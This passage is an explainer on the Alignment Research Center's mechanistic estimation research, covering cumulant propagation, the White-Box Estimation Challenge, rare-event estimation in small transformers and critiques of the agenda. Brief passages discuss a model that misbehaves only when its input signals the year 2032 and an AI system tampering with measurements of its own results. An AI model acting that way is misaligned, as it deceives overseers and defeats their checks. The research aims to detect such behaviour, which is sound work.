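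The errors of the fast method can be large. If the earlier row, in which neighbours have covariance 0.9, had 1,000 quantities instead of five, setting the unknown covariances to zero would give their alternating sum a variance of about −798. The maximum-entropy guess would be about 53, and it is easy to compute for a row. But Christiano and colleagues say that if no fast method can improve on an estimate of zero in general, some of their optimism about heuristic estimators would be in doubt.

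### Why maximum entropy fails for higher cumulants

Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0, and a fourth cumulant of 100, and nobody has computed the sixth. The fourth moment is 3 + 100 = 103. If we set the sixth cumulant to zero, the sixth moment is 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515, and

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

The 2022 paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 as the fourth moment, but 100 is the fourth cumulant. The result is impossible with either value. The sixth moment here must be at least 103², or 10,609. It equals 10,609 if X is √103 or −√103 with probability 1/206 each, and zero otherwise.

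Maximum entropy does not help here, because no distribution attains the maximum. Suppose a normal variable's value is replaced with 100 or −100 one time in a million. This adds about 100 to the fourth moment, as required, and hardly changes the variance or the entropy, but it adds a million to the sixth moment. As the extreme values become rarer and larger, the entropy approaches that of the normal distribution, while the sixth moment grows without limit. The guess for the sixth cumulant would therefore be infinite.

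In other cases a maximum-entropy distribution exists but is hard to find. For example, if we know the joint distribution of every set of five out of six variables, the maximum-entropy distribution gives a definite guess for the average product of all six. Christiano and colleagues do not know how to approximate such guesses in polynomial time.

Boolean circuits have the same problem. Suppose exactly one of three conditions always holds, and each holds a third of the time. Each pair has covariance −1/9, since no two ever hold together. With no three-way cumulant, the estimated probability that all three hold is

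1/27 − 3 × (1/3 × 1/9) = −2/27.

Setting higher cumulants to zero works better when they are small. They are small on average in wide random neural networks, where ARC still uses cumulant propagation.

### The permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix

Christiano and colleagues use the permanent to show that the need to guess missing moments can arise even in a plain sum. A matrix of real numbers is positive semidefinite if it is the covariance matrix of some set of variables, and the permanent of such a matrix is never negative. In *Optimal e^((γ+o(1))n)-Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices*, Anari and Ebrahimnejad (2026) include a short proof, using Wick's theorem, that the permanent is the average of |Z₁|²|Z₂|²...|Zₙ|², where the Z's are complex normal variables with the given covariances.

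The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! terms, and an argument might compute some of them and treat the rest as zero. For the 3 × 3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else, one term is 1, three are 1/4, and two are −1/8, so the permanent is 3/2. An argument that computes only the two negative terms gives an estimate of −1/4.

If the X's are normal variables with this covariance matrix, the average of (X₁X₂X₃)² is a sum of the same terms with different weights. The two negative terms each have weight 4, so they add up to −1. Cumulant propagation can produce a partial sum like this.

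Replacing −1/4 with zero would mean assuming that the four missing terms add up to 1/4. Christiano and colleagues have a better estimator for some sets of terms, including this one. Each term of a permanent corresponds to a way of rearranging the columns, and their method works if any two rearrangements in the set give the same result in either order. They do not know how to extend it to other sets.

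Mathematicians have since found how accurately an efficient algorithm can approximate the permanent of a PSD matrix without such arguments. *Simply Exponential Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2017), the best result when Christiano and colleagues wrote, gave an approximation to within a factor of about 4.84ⁿ. In *On approximability of the Permanent of PSD matrices* (2024), Ebrahimnejad, Nagda and Oveis Gharan proved the NP-hardness result mentioned earlier, which puts the limit at about e^(γn), or 1.78ⁿ, where γ is Euler's constant. Anari and Ebrahimnejad, who each obtained the proof from OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Pro, gave an algorithm that essentially reaches this limit. For n = 100, this reduces the factor from more than 10⁶⁸ to about 10²⁵.

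The logarithm of the permanent equals the maximum value of a certain formula over all probability distributions. Searching all distributions is infeasible, so the algorithm searches only normal ones, which lowers the maximum by at most γ for each row of the matrix. For the 3 × 3 example, this shows that the permanent is between 0.86 and 4.86.

Unlike a partial sum, this estimate is never negative. But the algorithm takes only the matrix as input, so it cannot use an argument that certain terms are especially large. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that can use any such argument and still respect the proof that the total is not negative.

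## Estimating random networks without running them

Nobody can guarantee that cumulant propagation will be accurate on an arbitrary circuit. But Wu and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for wide MLPs with random weights, a refined version needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. Their algorithm estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network.

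### The cost of sampling

These are the same random ReLU networks as before, with L hidden layers of n neurons each and a final matrix that maps the last hidden layer to n outputs. The weight variance of 2/n keeps the outputs at about the same scale at any width. The task is to estimate each output's average over standard normal inputs for a given set of weights.

With N random samples, the mean squared error is about 1/N, so reducing it to ε² takes about 1/ε² samples. Each sample takes about n² multiplications per layer, so for a given depth the total time grows as n²/ε².

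Wu and colleagues' best algorithm takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling. The guarantee covers the average error over random weights, and the depth must stay fixed as the width n grows. The target ε² must be of order 1/n² or smaller, but ε can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. At width 256, sampling would need about 65,000 runs to reach an ε² of 1/n². The proof requires polynomial activations instead of ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it to ReLU with more effort.

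### One layer at a time

The algorithm first fixes K, the highest order of cumulant it tracks. With K = 1, it tracks the mean of each neuron and the average variance across the layer. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1.

In the first layer, each neuron's weighted sum has mean 0. Its variance is the average input variance times the sum of the neuron's squared weights, or about 2. The algorithm treats the sum as normally distributed, which gives the neuron's ReLU output a mean of about 0.56 and a mean square of about 1. The output's variance is therefore 1 − 0.56², or about 0.68.

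In the second layer, the neurons' means begin to differ because each is a different weighted sum of the first layer's averages. These means are typically about 0.8 in size, with either sign, and the variance is about 1.36. A neuron with mean 0.8 has an average ReLU output of about 0.97, while one with mean −0.8 has an average of about 0.17. The algorithm carries these differences through the remaining layers and returns the means of the final outputs.

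With K = 2, the estimator also tracks the full covariance matrix. The ReLU step multiplies the covariance of two neurons by each neuron's probability of being positive, which gives the first term of the Hermite expansion. With larger K, it also tracks third cumulants, fourth cumulants and so on.

The mean squared error falls as 1/n^K, and the basic algorithm's running time grows as n^(K+1). To reach an error of 1/n³, for example, sampling takes time of order n⁵ and the basic algorithm takes n⁴. A slightly stricter target requires K = 4, which raises the basic algorithm's time to n⁵ and removes its advantage. Storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the time by a factor of n, so the best version is still faster than sampling at that target.

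### What the 2022 version lacked

Other researchers had already propagated means and covariances through neural networks, and Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output in 1999. Christiano and colleagues described the general method for higher cumulants in 2022. Wu and colleagues added an error analysis showing that the obvious way to apply the method to a wide network omits important terms. ARC says it found these details only after it set out to beat sampling.

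The first Hermite term misses part of each cumulant in which the same neuron appears more than once, and the missing share does not shrink with width. The same happens with the variance of a ReLU output. Expanding powers of ReLU as well as ReLU itself fixes this, and calculating variances directly is the K = 2 case of this method.

The other problem arises when K is odd. Fourth cumulants in which two neurons each appear twice are of order 1/n, as large as the third cumulants, so an algorithm that stops at third order still has to account for them. It needs only their sum, because each neuron in the next layer takes a random mixture of all of them and their differences mostly average out. The average variance plays the same role when K = 1.

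When Wu and colleagues removed both changes, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider, and at width 256 the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

The compact storage leaves the estimates unchanged. A layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million third cumulants, counting each ordering of the neurons separately, but for a layer of width n the algorithm can represent them with a number of values proportional to n² instead of n³. However, the number of operations now grows as L² instead of L, where L is the number of layers. By the paper's counts, at width 256 and K = 3, the compact version needs about a fifth as many operations with 4 hidden layers but slightly more with 32.

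### Accuracy at realistic sizes

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

With 4 hidden layers and width 256, their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than 1/100 of the FLOPs. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, was only 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling.

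The advantage shrinks with depth. At 8 hidden layers, the version with K = 4 did worse than sampling. The conjectured bound on the error is a constant times (L/n)^K, which roughly fits the measurements. With K = 3, doubling the depth multiplies this bound by eight, whereas sampling's error does not grow with depth. In narrow, deep networks, raising K can make the estimate worse.

The FLOP counts also make the current software look faster than it is. The program repeatedly calculates many cumulants that are equal by symmetry, but Wu and colleagues left this redundant work out of the count. The program also spends most of its running time on a small share of the operations, which it performs slowly in Python. In actual time on a GPU, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but ARC acknowledges that they often lose. Wu and colleagues expect better software to fix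 this.

### Rare outputs

Sampling is weakest on rare events. To test this case, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network of width 256 with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3.

Sampling used 5,695 runs, which took about as much computation as the compact algorithm with K = 3. An event with a probability well below 1 in 5,695 will usually not occur in that many runs, so sampling does worse than guessing zero. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. It remained better than every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

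Third cumulants matter much more for tail probabilities than for ordinary averages. Suppose a variable has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.02. To first order, the third cumulant changes the probability of exceeding 0 by about 0.3% and the probability of exceeding 5 by about 41%. Wu and colleagues also tried estimating the tail by fitting a normal distribution to sampled inputs to the final step. Adding a sampled third cumulant improved that estimate, and calculating the cumulants from the weights improved it further.

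### Training on the estimate

An estimate calculated from the weights changes smoothly as the weights change, so gradient descent can use it to train a network. Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher had random weights, and both networks had 4 hidden layers, of width 16 in the teacher and 8 in the student.

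The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. For one output A of the teacher and the matching output B of the student, this is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

They estimated all of these quantities together by treating the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice, and applying the algorithm with K = 2. They compared this "mechanistic distillation" with ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about the same amount of computation per step.

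The student learned successfully, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The authors suggest two reasons. First, the algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the student's weights less random. Second, the algorithm's errors are systematic, so they can push every step in the same wrong direction, while random sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps.

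### Averages of random products

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to quantities of the form

E[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × ... × F(c_k, x)],

where the c's are fixed random data and the average is over x. If each c is a random clause and F is 1 when the assignment x makes it true, this is the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula.

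The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, since the exact product would quickly become unmanageable. Each simplification keeps the components likely to matter most to the final average and discards the rest. Because the distribution of the remaining factors is known, we can calculate which components they will typically correlate with most strongly, and those are the ones to keep.

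One example is estimating the probability that a random point x lies in all of k random half-spaces. Each half-space is the set of points x for which the dot product v·x is at least zero, where v is a vector of length 1. If lying in each half-space were independent of lying in the others, the probability would be 1/2ᵏ.

Here the components to keep are polynomials of low degree. ARC sets the degree to the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², where n is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, with an accuracy target that matches 100 samples, d is 1. Let h₁(x) be 1 if x is in the first half-space and 0 otherwise. If the coordinates of x are standard normal, the best approximation to h₁ of degree 1 is

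h₁(x) ≈ 1/2 + 0.399 v₁·x.

Multiplying this by h₂ and again finding the best approximation of degree 1 gives

h₁(x)h₂(x) ≈ 1/4 + v₁·v₂/(2π) + 0.199(v₁ + v₂)·x.

Finally, we multiply by h₃ and take the average, which gives

1/8 + (v₁·v₂ + v₁·v₃ + v₂·v₃)/(4π).

If the three dot products are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.05, the estimate is 14.49%. The exact answer is 14.50%, while assuming independence gives 12.5%. With 100 random samples, the typical error would be about 3.5 percentage points.

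This case is easy because there are only three half-spaces. For larger numbers of random half-spaces, and for counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas, ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They compare less well with sampling on the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. Estimating the permanent is trivial for random matrices of 1s and −1s, because the terms are uncorrelated and almost cancel, so guessing zero is far more accurate than any feasible amount of sampling.

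### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. Entrants had to estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks within a fixed number of FLOPs. They could use any method, including sampling, and the organisers encouraged them to use language models. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* strongly predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

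An entry's score was its mean squared error on the final layer multiplied by the share of the budget it used, so lower was better. AIcrowd set a minimum for the multiplier so that inaccurate entries couldn't win by using very little of the budget. It planned to decide the prizes by running the entries again on new networks.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) specifies networks of width 256 and depth 32, a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per network, and $50,000 in prizes. The budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times. Wu and colleagues' operation counts imply that their algorithm would use about 1% of the budget with K = 2 and well over the whole budget with K = 3.

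Sampling did better at this shape. An entrant, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, used a language model to help compile the published methods and the public scores, which include these:

| Phase 1 entry or reference | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Top public entry, method unpublished | 0.18 |
| Team Puffi, sampling corrected with cumulants | 0.91 |
| skye_nygaard, evenly spread directions | 1.55 |
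| Ordinary sampling | 6.47 |
| Team Puffi, cumulants without sampling | 16.5 |

Doubling the input of these networks doubles the output, so many of the strongest published entries averaged only over input directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) and several other entries used a known arrangement of directions that covers the sphere very evenly. The full arrangement has 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, and each axis gives two opposite directions, for a total of 66,048 directions. Any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle, about 86 degrees. Entrants also saved computation by skipping neurons that almost never fired.

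The method still counts as sampling under ARC's working rule, even though these directions are not random, because it assumes that the network behaves elsewhere as it does in the directions examined. One entrant proved that, in the limit of infinite width, no fixed set of the same number of directions with positive weights can beat the even arrangement by more than 0.023% on the measure used. The top entry's error was about a fifth of the even arrangement's, so it presumably did something else, such as adapting to each network.

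Team Puffi also improved on ARC's algorithm without sampling. They kept third-order propagation but approximated the fourth cumulants differently. On 30 test networks, their error was 77% lower than that of ARC's compact algorithm at K = 3 and 48% lower than at K = 4. It was still about eight times the error from using the evenly spread directions, so the error of ARC's algorithm at K = 3 was about 35 times as large as the directions gave on those networks.

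Cumulants were more useful as a correction to sampling. Team Puffi calculated the averages at the ninth layer from cumulants, compared them with the sampled averages there, and used the difference to adjust the final estimate. This reduced the error by 17.6%.

AI systems did much of the work. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry writes that language-model agents ran most of the experiments in the last wave of write-ups, with people directing and checking them. One entrant, who submitted an 82-page report, did not open a code editor during the competition. AI-assisted entrants beat ARC's algorithm at this width and depth, but the write-ups do not describe an AI system doing so without human direction.

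The Phase 1 scores are provisional. The organisers removed two leading entries whose scores no published technique could explain, and another entrant disclosed that one of their scores relied on an error in the FLOP counter. The 50 public test networks also seem to have been unusually easy.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) confirms that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. To make cumulant methods more competitive, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. The new budget still allows about 65,000 runs, but if the error of cumulant propagation grows as (L/n)^K, the change makes that error 64 times smaller for K = 2. Phase 2 offered $100,000 in prizes and closed on 17 October. One entrant gave 15 November as the date the winners would be announced. Official results for either phase do not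 appear to be public yet, so it is unclear whether the new shape put cumulant methods ahead.

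## From random networks to trained ones

Wu and colleagues proved that their algorithm beats sampling on average over random weights, but a network with random weights does nothing useful. Training adjusts the weights to work together, and an estimator that treats them as random can miss the effects. ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture about how well a mechanistic estimator can do on any network, trained or not.

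### The matching sampling principle

The principle concerns a function M_θ(c, x), where θ is a list of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The task is to average the function's output over random values of x. The context, c, stays fixed during the averaging and determines which average to estimate. ARC conjectures that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has some advice π of about the same length as θ or shorter, such that for every tolerance ε:

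- G(θ, π, c, ε) takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running M_θ 1/ε² times.
- The squared error of its estimate, averaged over random values of c, is at most ε² times the average variance of M_θ(c, x) over x.
- G is mechanistic.

Averaging 1/ε² random samples would take the same time and give the same error. The conjecture is not fully formal, because nobody has defined "mechanistic".

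The context prevents the trivial solution of putting the answer in the advice, because the same advice has to help with a huge number of possible questions. For example, θ could be the weights of a chess program, c a position, and x the random choices in the rest of the game. The advice would then have to help estimate the chance of winning from a typical position.

The average-case form has no θ and no advice, and c is the whole network. The claim is then that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. Wu and colleagues proved a version of this for wide MLPs.

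Advice only helps if someone can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" form of the principle. A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm uses the same seed to produce the advice in about the same time. The explaining algorithm can therefore follow every step of training. If it takes as long as training does, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

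G does not have to check the advice. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. The explaining algorithm can report that this average is unusually high, but it may have no short proof of this.

### Why ARC only asks for a match

ARC adopted this goal in 2025. Before then, it had no benchmark for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, recalls that ARC used to set formal requirements for explanations, but that it was hard to see why any particular one was necessary. ARC can test by experiment or proof whether an estimator beats sampling. With such an estimator, developers could search for inputs likely to cause a catastrophe, estimate how often the network causes one on them, and train the network to lower that estimate.

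It is hard to do much better than sampling when a computation has no structure left to exploit. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends only on the first ten, with no pattern among the 1,024 cases. Given advice that the other 90 bits don't matter, a mechanistic estimator with time for 512 runs can check half of the cases and assume that the rest average one half. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

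ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling, even in cases like this, will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure. The principle does not imply that it will.

### Why a guess of zero looks accurate

A combination lock shows why the step matters. Suppose exactly one of a lock's 10,000 four-digit combinations opens it, and we want to estimate the probability that a random combination works. Guessing zero gives a squared error of only 10⁻⁸. If we instead try N random combinations and report the share that work, the mean squared error is about 10⁻⁴/N. With 1,000 tries, that is ten times worse than guessing zero, and we need more than 10,000 tries to do better. But guessing zero doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the lock can open.

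Knowing how the lock works helps us estimate what share of combinations open it. If an X-ray shows that the first digit must be 8, we can try only combinations that start with 8 and divide their success rate by ten. This reduces the mean squared error tenfold for the same number of tries.

The matching sampling principle also uses squared error. For this lock, a guess of zero satisfies the principle's accuracy condition at every tolerance that corresponds to fewer than 10,000 samples. An estimator could therefore match sampling and still provide no information about events too rare for sampling to detect.

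Tests on rare events need a measure that depends on the ratio between the true probability, p, and the estimate, q. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate q equals p. An estimate ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, however small p is. The loss grows without limit as q approaches zero. Someone unsure of p still minimizes their expected loss by reporting their expected value of p.

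### A test on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested four estimation methods on trained language models with one, two and four layers. These models are transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, and give a score to each of 48,262 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The task was to estimate how often a particular token gets the highest score on random inputs, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, so the target token would usually not appear in ordinary sampling.

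Their main method based on the presumption of independence, called quadratic logit decomposition, samples the vector of 512 numbers from which the model computes its scores. It splits each sampled vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples, and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the token wins only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual with a probability of one in 10,000. The samples will contain six or seven unusual versions of each part, but probably no vector where both are unusual. After combining the parts, the token wins in about 43 of the artificial samples, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million.

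They compared this with importance sampling, which favors inputs that are likely to produce the target token and then corrects for the bias. If it draws an input 1,000 times as often as usual, a hit from that input counts as only 1/1,000 of a hit. One version adjusted the probability of each input token separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changed an input one token at a time in a random walk and did better on the larger models, where interactions between tokens probably matter more.

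Both versions of importance sampling beat the decomposition method, which beat the best constant guess. Wu and Hilton used that constant as a stand-in for ordinary sampling. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution was barely better than the constant. The decomposition method is only partly mechanistic by ARC's current standard, because it relies on sampled activations and analyzes only the model's last layer.

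Importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the rare event, which is sometimes impossible. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write documents from 2032 convincing enough to trigger the change. A mechanistic estimator might detect that the model misbehaves when three particular neurons fire together, and estimate how often that happens on documents with randomised details, without finding an input that triggers it. Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown that this works in realistic transformers.

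A later test on the same models complicates the ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, because importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is undefined. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They scored the unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero.

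Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that moves sampled activations towards the rare event in stages and multiplies the estimated probabilities of the stages. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition method did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling's lead in the 2024 test may therefore be partly due to the adjustment. The new method is also a form of sampling, so it does not strengthen the case for mechanistic estimates.

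### What training changes

In a wide random network the low-order cumulants matter most, but training can make a particular high-order cumulant large, for example if the network learns to respond to a combination of ten features. A layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten different neurons, so the estimator can't track a cumulant for every group and has to rely on advice about which ones to track.

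ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights. For the inductive step, ARC wants an algorithm that updates the advice after each small change that training makes to the weights.

Following a network through training could reveal structure that might be impossible to find in the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling code, is possible. With this method, no efficient observer can tell which of two programs a scrambled version came from, provided the programs are the same size and always give the same outputs. ARC's Michael Winer argues that analysing network weights scrambled this way could be hopeless, but that an observer who watched training add the structure could still record it.

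### Advice as compression

ARC's current best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. Suppose a matrix of a million weights is random noise plus a pattern, and the pattern comes from multiplying each number in one list of 1,000 by each number in another. The advice could be the two lists. Given the pattern, the rest of the matrix is random, so an estimator designed for random weights might be able to handle it. More generally, the advice would describe a structured distribution from which the actual weights look like a typical draw. This would turn a hard case of the matching sampling principle into an average one.

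The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This is a poor measure of structure, because a random string has high complexity but no structure. Winer prefers a related measure called sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member. A random string has low sophistication, because "all strings of this length" describes such a set.

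The time needed to undo the compression matters too. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, can be described very briefly by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But recovering the weights from that description means repeating the whole training process. Winer suggests the advice might have to include a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

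ARC thinks its compression proposal does not work quite as stated, because of a counterexample to the simplest version. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a network applies such a function to its own weights and uses the result as the weights for the rest of its computation. Suppose also that someone has searched through about a trillion sets of weights to find one whose result begins with 40 zeros. The result has an obvious pattern, but the original weights still look random. No fast program can use the pattern to compress them, because recovering them would mean repeating the search. The advice would have to compress the result of the one-way function instead.

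Winer calls these ideas half-baked and admits ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires advice. He says good small examples would be very valuable and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

ARC has made the most progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and the second can be anything. It wants an estimator that matches sampling for every choice of second-layer weights, on average over the first layer. When the second layer is trained, ARC also wants to compute the advice given to the estimator from a record of the training, in time proportional to the record's length.

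Ordinary cumulant propagation may fail here because a badly chosen second layer can make high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the output, before its final activation function, with a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of each degree in the Hermite expansion form an array: a list for degree 1, a matrix for degree 2, and so on. The output's cumulants are sums over the ways of joining copies of these arrays. For the polynomial xy + yz + xz, with independent standard normal inputs, joining two copies of the matrix gives a variance of 3, and joining three in a ring gives a third cumulant of 6.

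The arrays serve as the advice. There is room for all the necessary arrays as long as the hidden layer's neurons outnumber the samples that sampling would use, and ARC believes it can learn them during training. The remaining problem is computing the sum, which has infinitely many terms. When ARC described this work in 2025, brute force worked if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but ARC did not yet have a fast enough method for more moderate sizes. It also warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

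Even tiny networks are hard to explain when all their weights come from training. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the networks in its AlgZoo collection would be a huge milestone. One AlgZoo network has 432 parameters and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers.

### Matolcsi's objections

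David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of its plans. He put the chance that the full agenda would work at about 0%, and said his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

Matolcsi's main objection concerns facts that a network learns from data. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains why they did. An explanation of the model has to take such facts as given. But it must not take "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as given, because that would hide the deception ARC wants to detect. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation can take as given.

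He also doubted that effort could be divided sensibly in a search for explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up the available effort rediscovering the theory of gravity and never reach the facts relevant to deception. ARC considered working backwards from a program that detects catastrophes to find out which parts of the network mattered, but Matolcsi said ARC had no actual plan for doing so.

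A third difficulty is that a model's success can depend on things outside it, such as search engines, other AI systems and people. We explain full supermarket shelves, without knowing the details, by saying that competent employees want to fill them. If we explain an AI system's good results the same way, by its competence and its goal of producing them, we cannot tell whether it achieved them honestly or tampered with the measurements.

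### ARC's reply

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. It now uses a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity being estimated, m is the amount of computation available, and π is advice given to the estimator. If X is a random quantity, G_m should be accurate without advice and become more accurate as m grows. If X comes from a trained network, a single π about the same size as the network should be enough for typical questions about it. A very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question.

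The advice now only has to describe structure. For the circuit that depends on ten bits, the advice would list those bits, and G_m would check as many of the 1,024 cases as its running time allowed. Nobody has to decide which of those cases deserve an explanation.

ARC also no longer accepts unexplained facts about a computation whose inputs and rules are fully specified. It once thought it might have to take "a queen is worth nine pawns" as given. Christiano now expects that a mechanistic estimate of how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning would be more accurate than an estimate from playing out games using the same amount of compute.

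Facts about the outside world still have to come from data, and Christiano wants to learn the simplest ones that are enough to explain the network's performance. An example of a simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts should not accept it without an explanation.

Winer gives a basic example of combining data with mechanistic estimates. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. We can estimate the mean from the samples, then calculate the average output over the resulting distribution. If the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and we want the probability that an input exceeds 3, then with many samples this method has a mean squared error about 69 times smaller than using the fraction of samples above 3.

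The reply largely removes the problem of dividing effort among explanations for self-contained computations, but only if the matching sampling principle is true. It does this by requiring the advice to capture everything the network has learned, which Christiano agrees makes the agenda look much more ambitious. It also makes failure easier to recognise, because ARC can no longer dismiss an unexplained behaviour of a self-contained computation as a fact about the world. The reply does not include a method for finding the advice.

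Networks trained on real data still pose the problem of dividing effort, because something must determine which facts about the world to learn. Christiano proposes training on similar prediction tasks to learn at least the facts that the network could have learned, but ARC has not tested this. He largely concedes the objection about other agents. If an AI system builds another one, ARC's methods would not guarantee that the new system is safe.

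### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood almost every surprising result of this kind. This bet is closely related to the no-coincidence principle.

The second, much riskier bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. People have discovered thousands of mathematical phenomena by hand and have usually explained them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated behaviour in neural networks, and Christiano hopes that it can also find the explanations. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%. The lack of a fully understood example with advice matters for this bet because even a proof that good advice always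 exists would not show how to find it.

Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its ambitious goals. To reach them, ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

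## Measuring how much remains unexplained

Christiano's two bets are about good explanations, so testing them requires a way to measure how good an explanation is. Jacob Hilton described one such measure, surprise accounting, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024).

The measure is modelled on a trade-off in proofs about neural networks. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer on a simple task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checks every input and gives the exact accuracy, while the shortest shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. In between, proofs that use more of the network's structure give a better bound for the same length. But every proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of unexamined interactions between parts of the network, which weakens the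 bound. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network that estimates these interactions instead, and the resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true value.

A proof's length and the tightness of its bound are in different units. Surprise accounting replaces them with two quantities measured in bits, so we can add them.

### A circuit that always outputs 1

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10 bits. The measure is

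total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation.

The first term counts the things in the explanation that worked out for no apparent reason. The second measures how improbable the fact still looks once we know the explanation. An explanation is better when the total of the two terms is lower.

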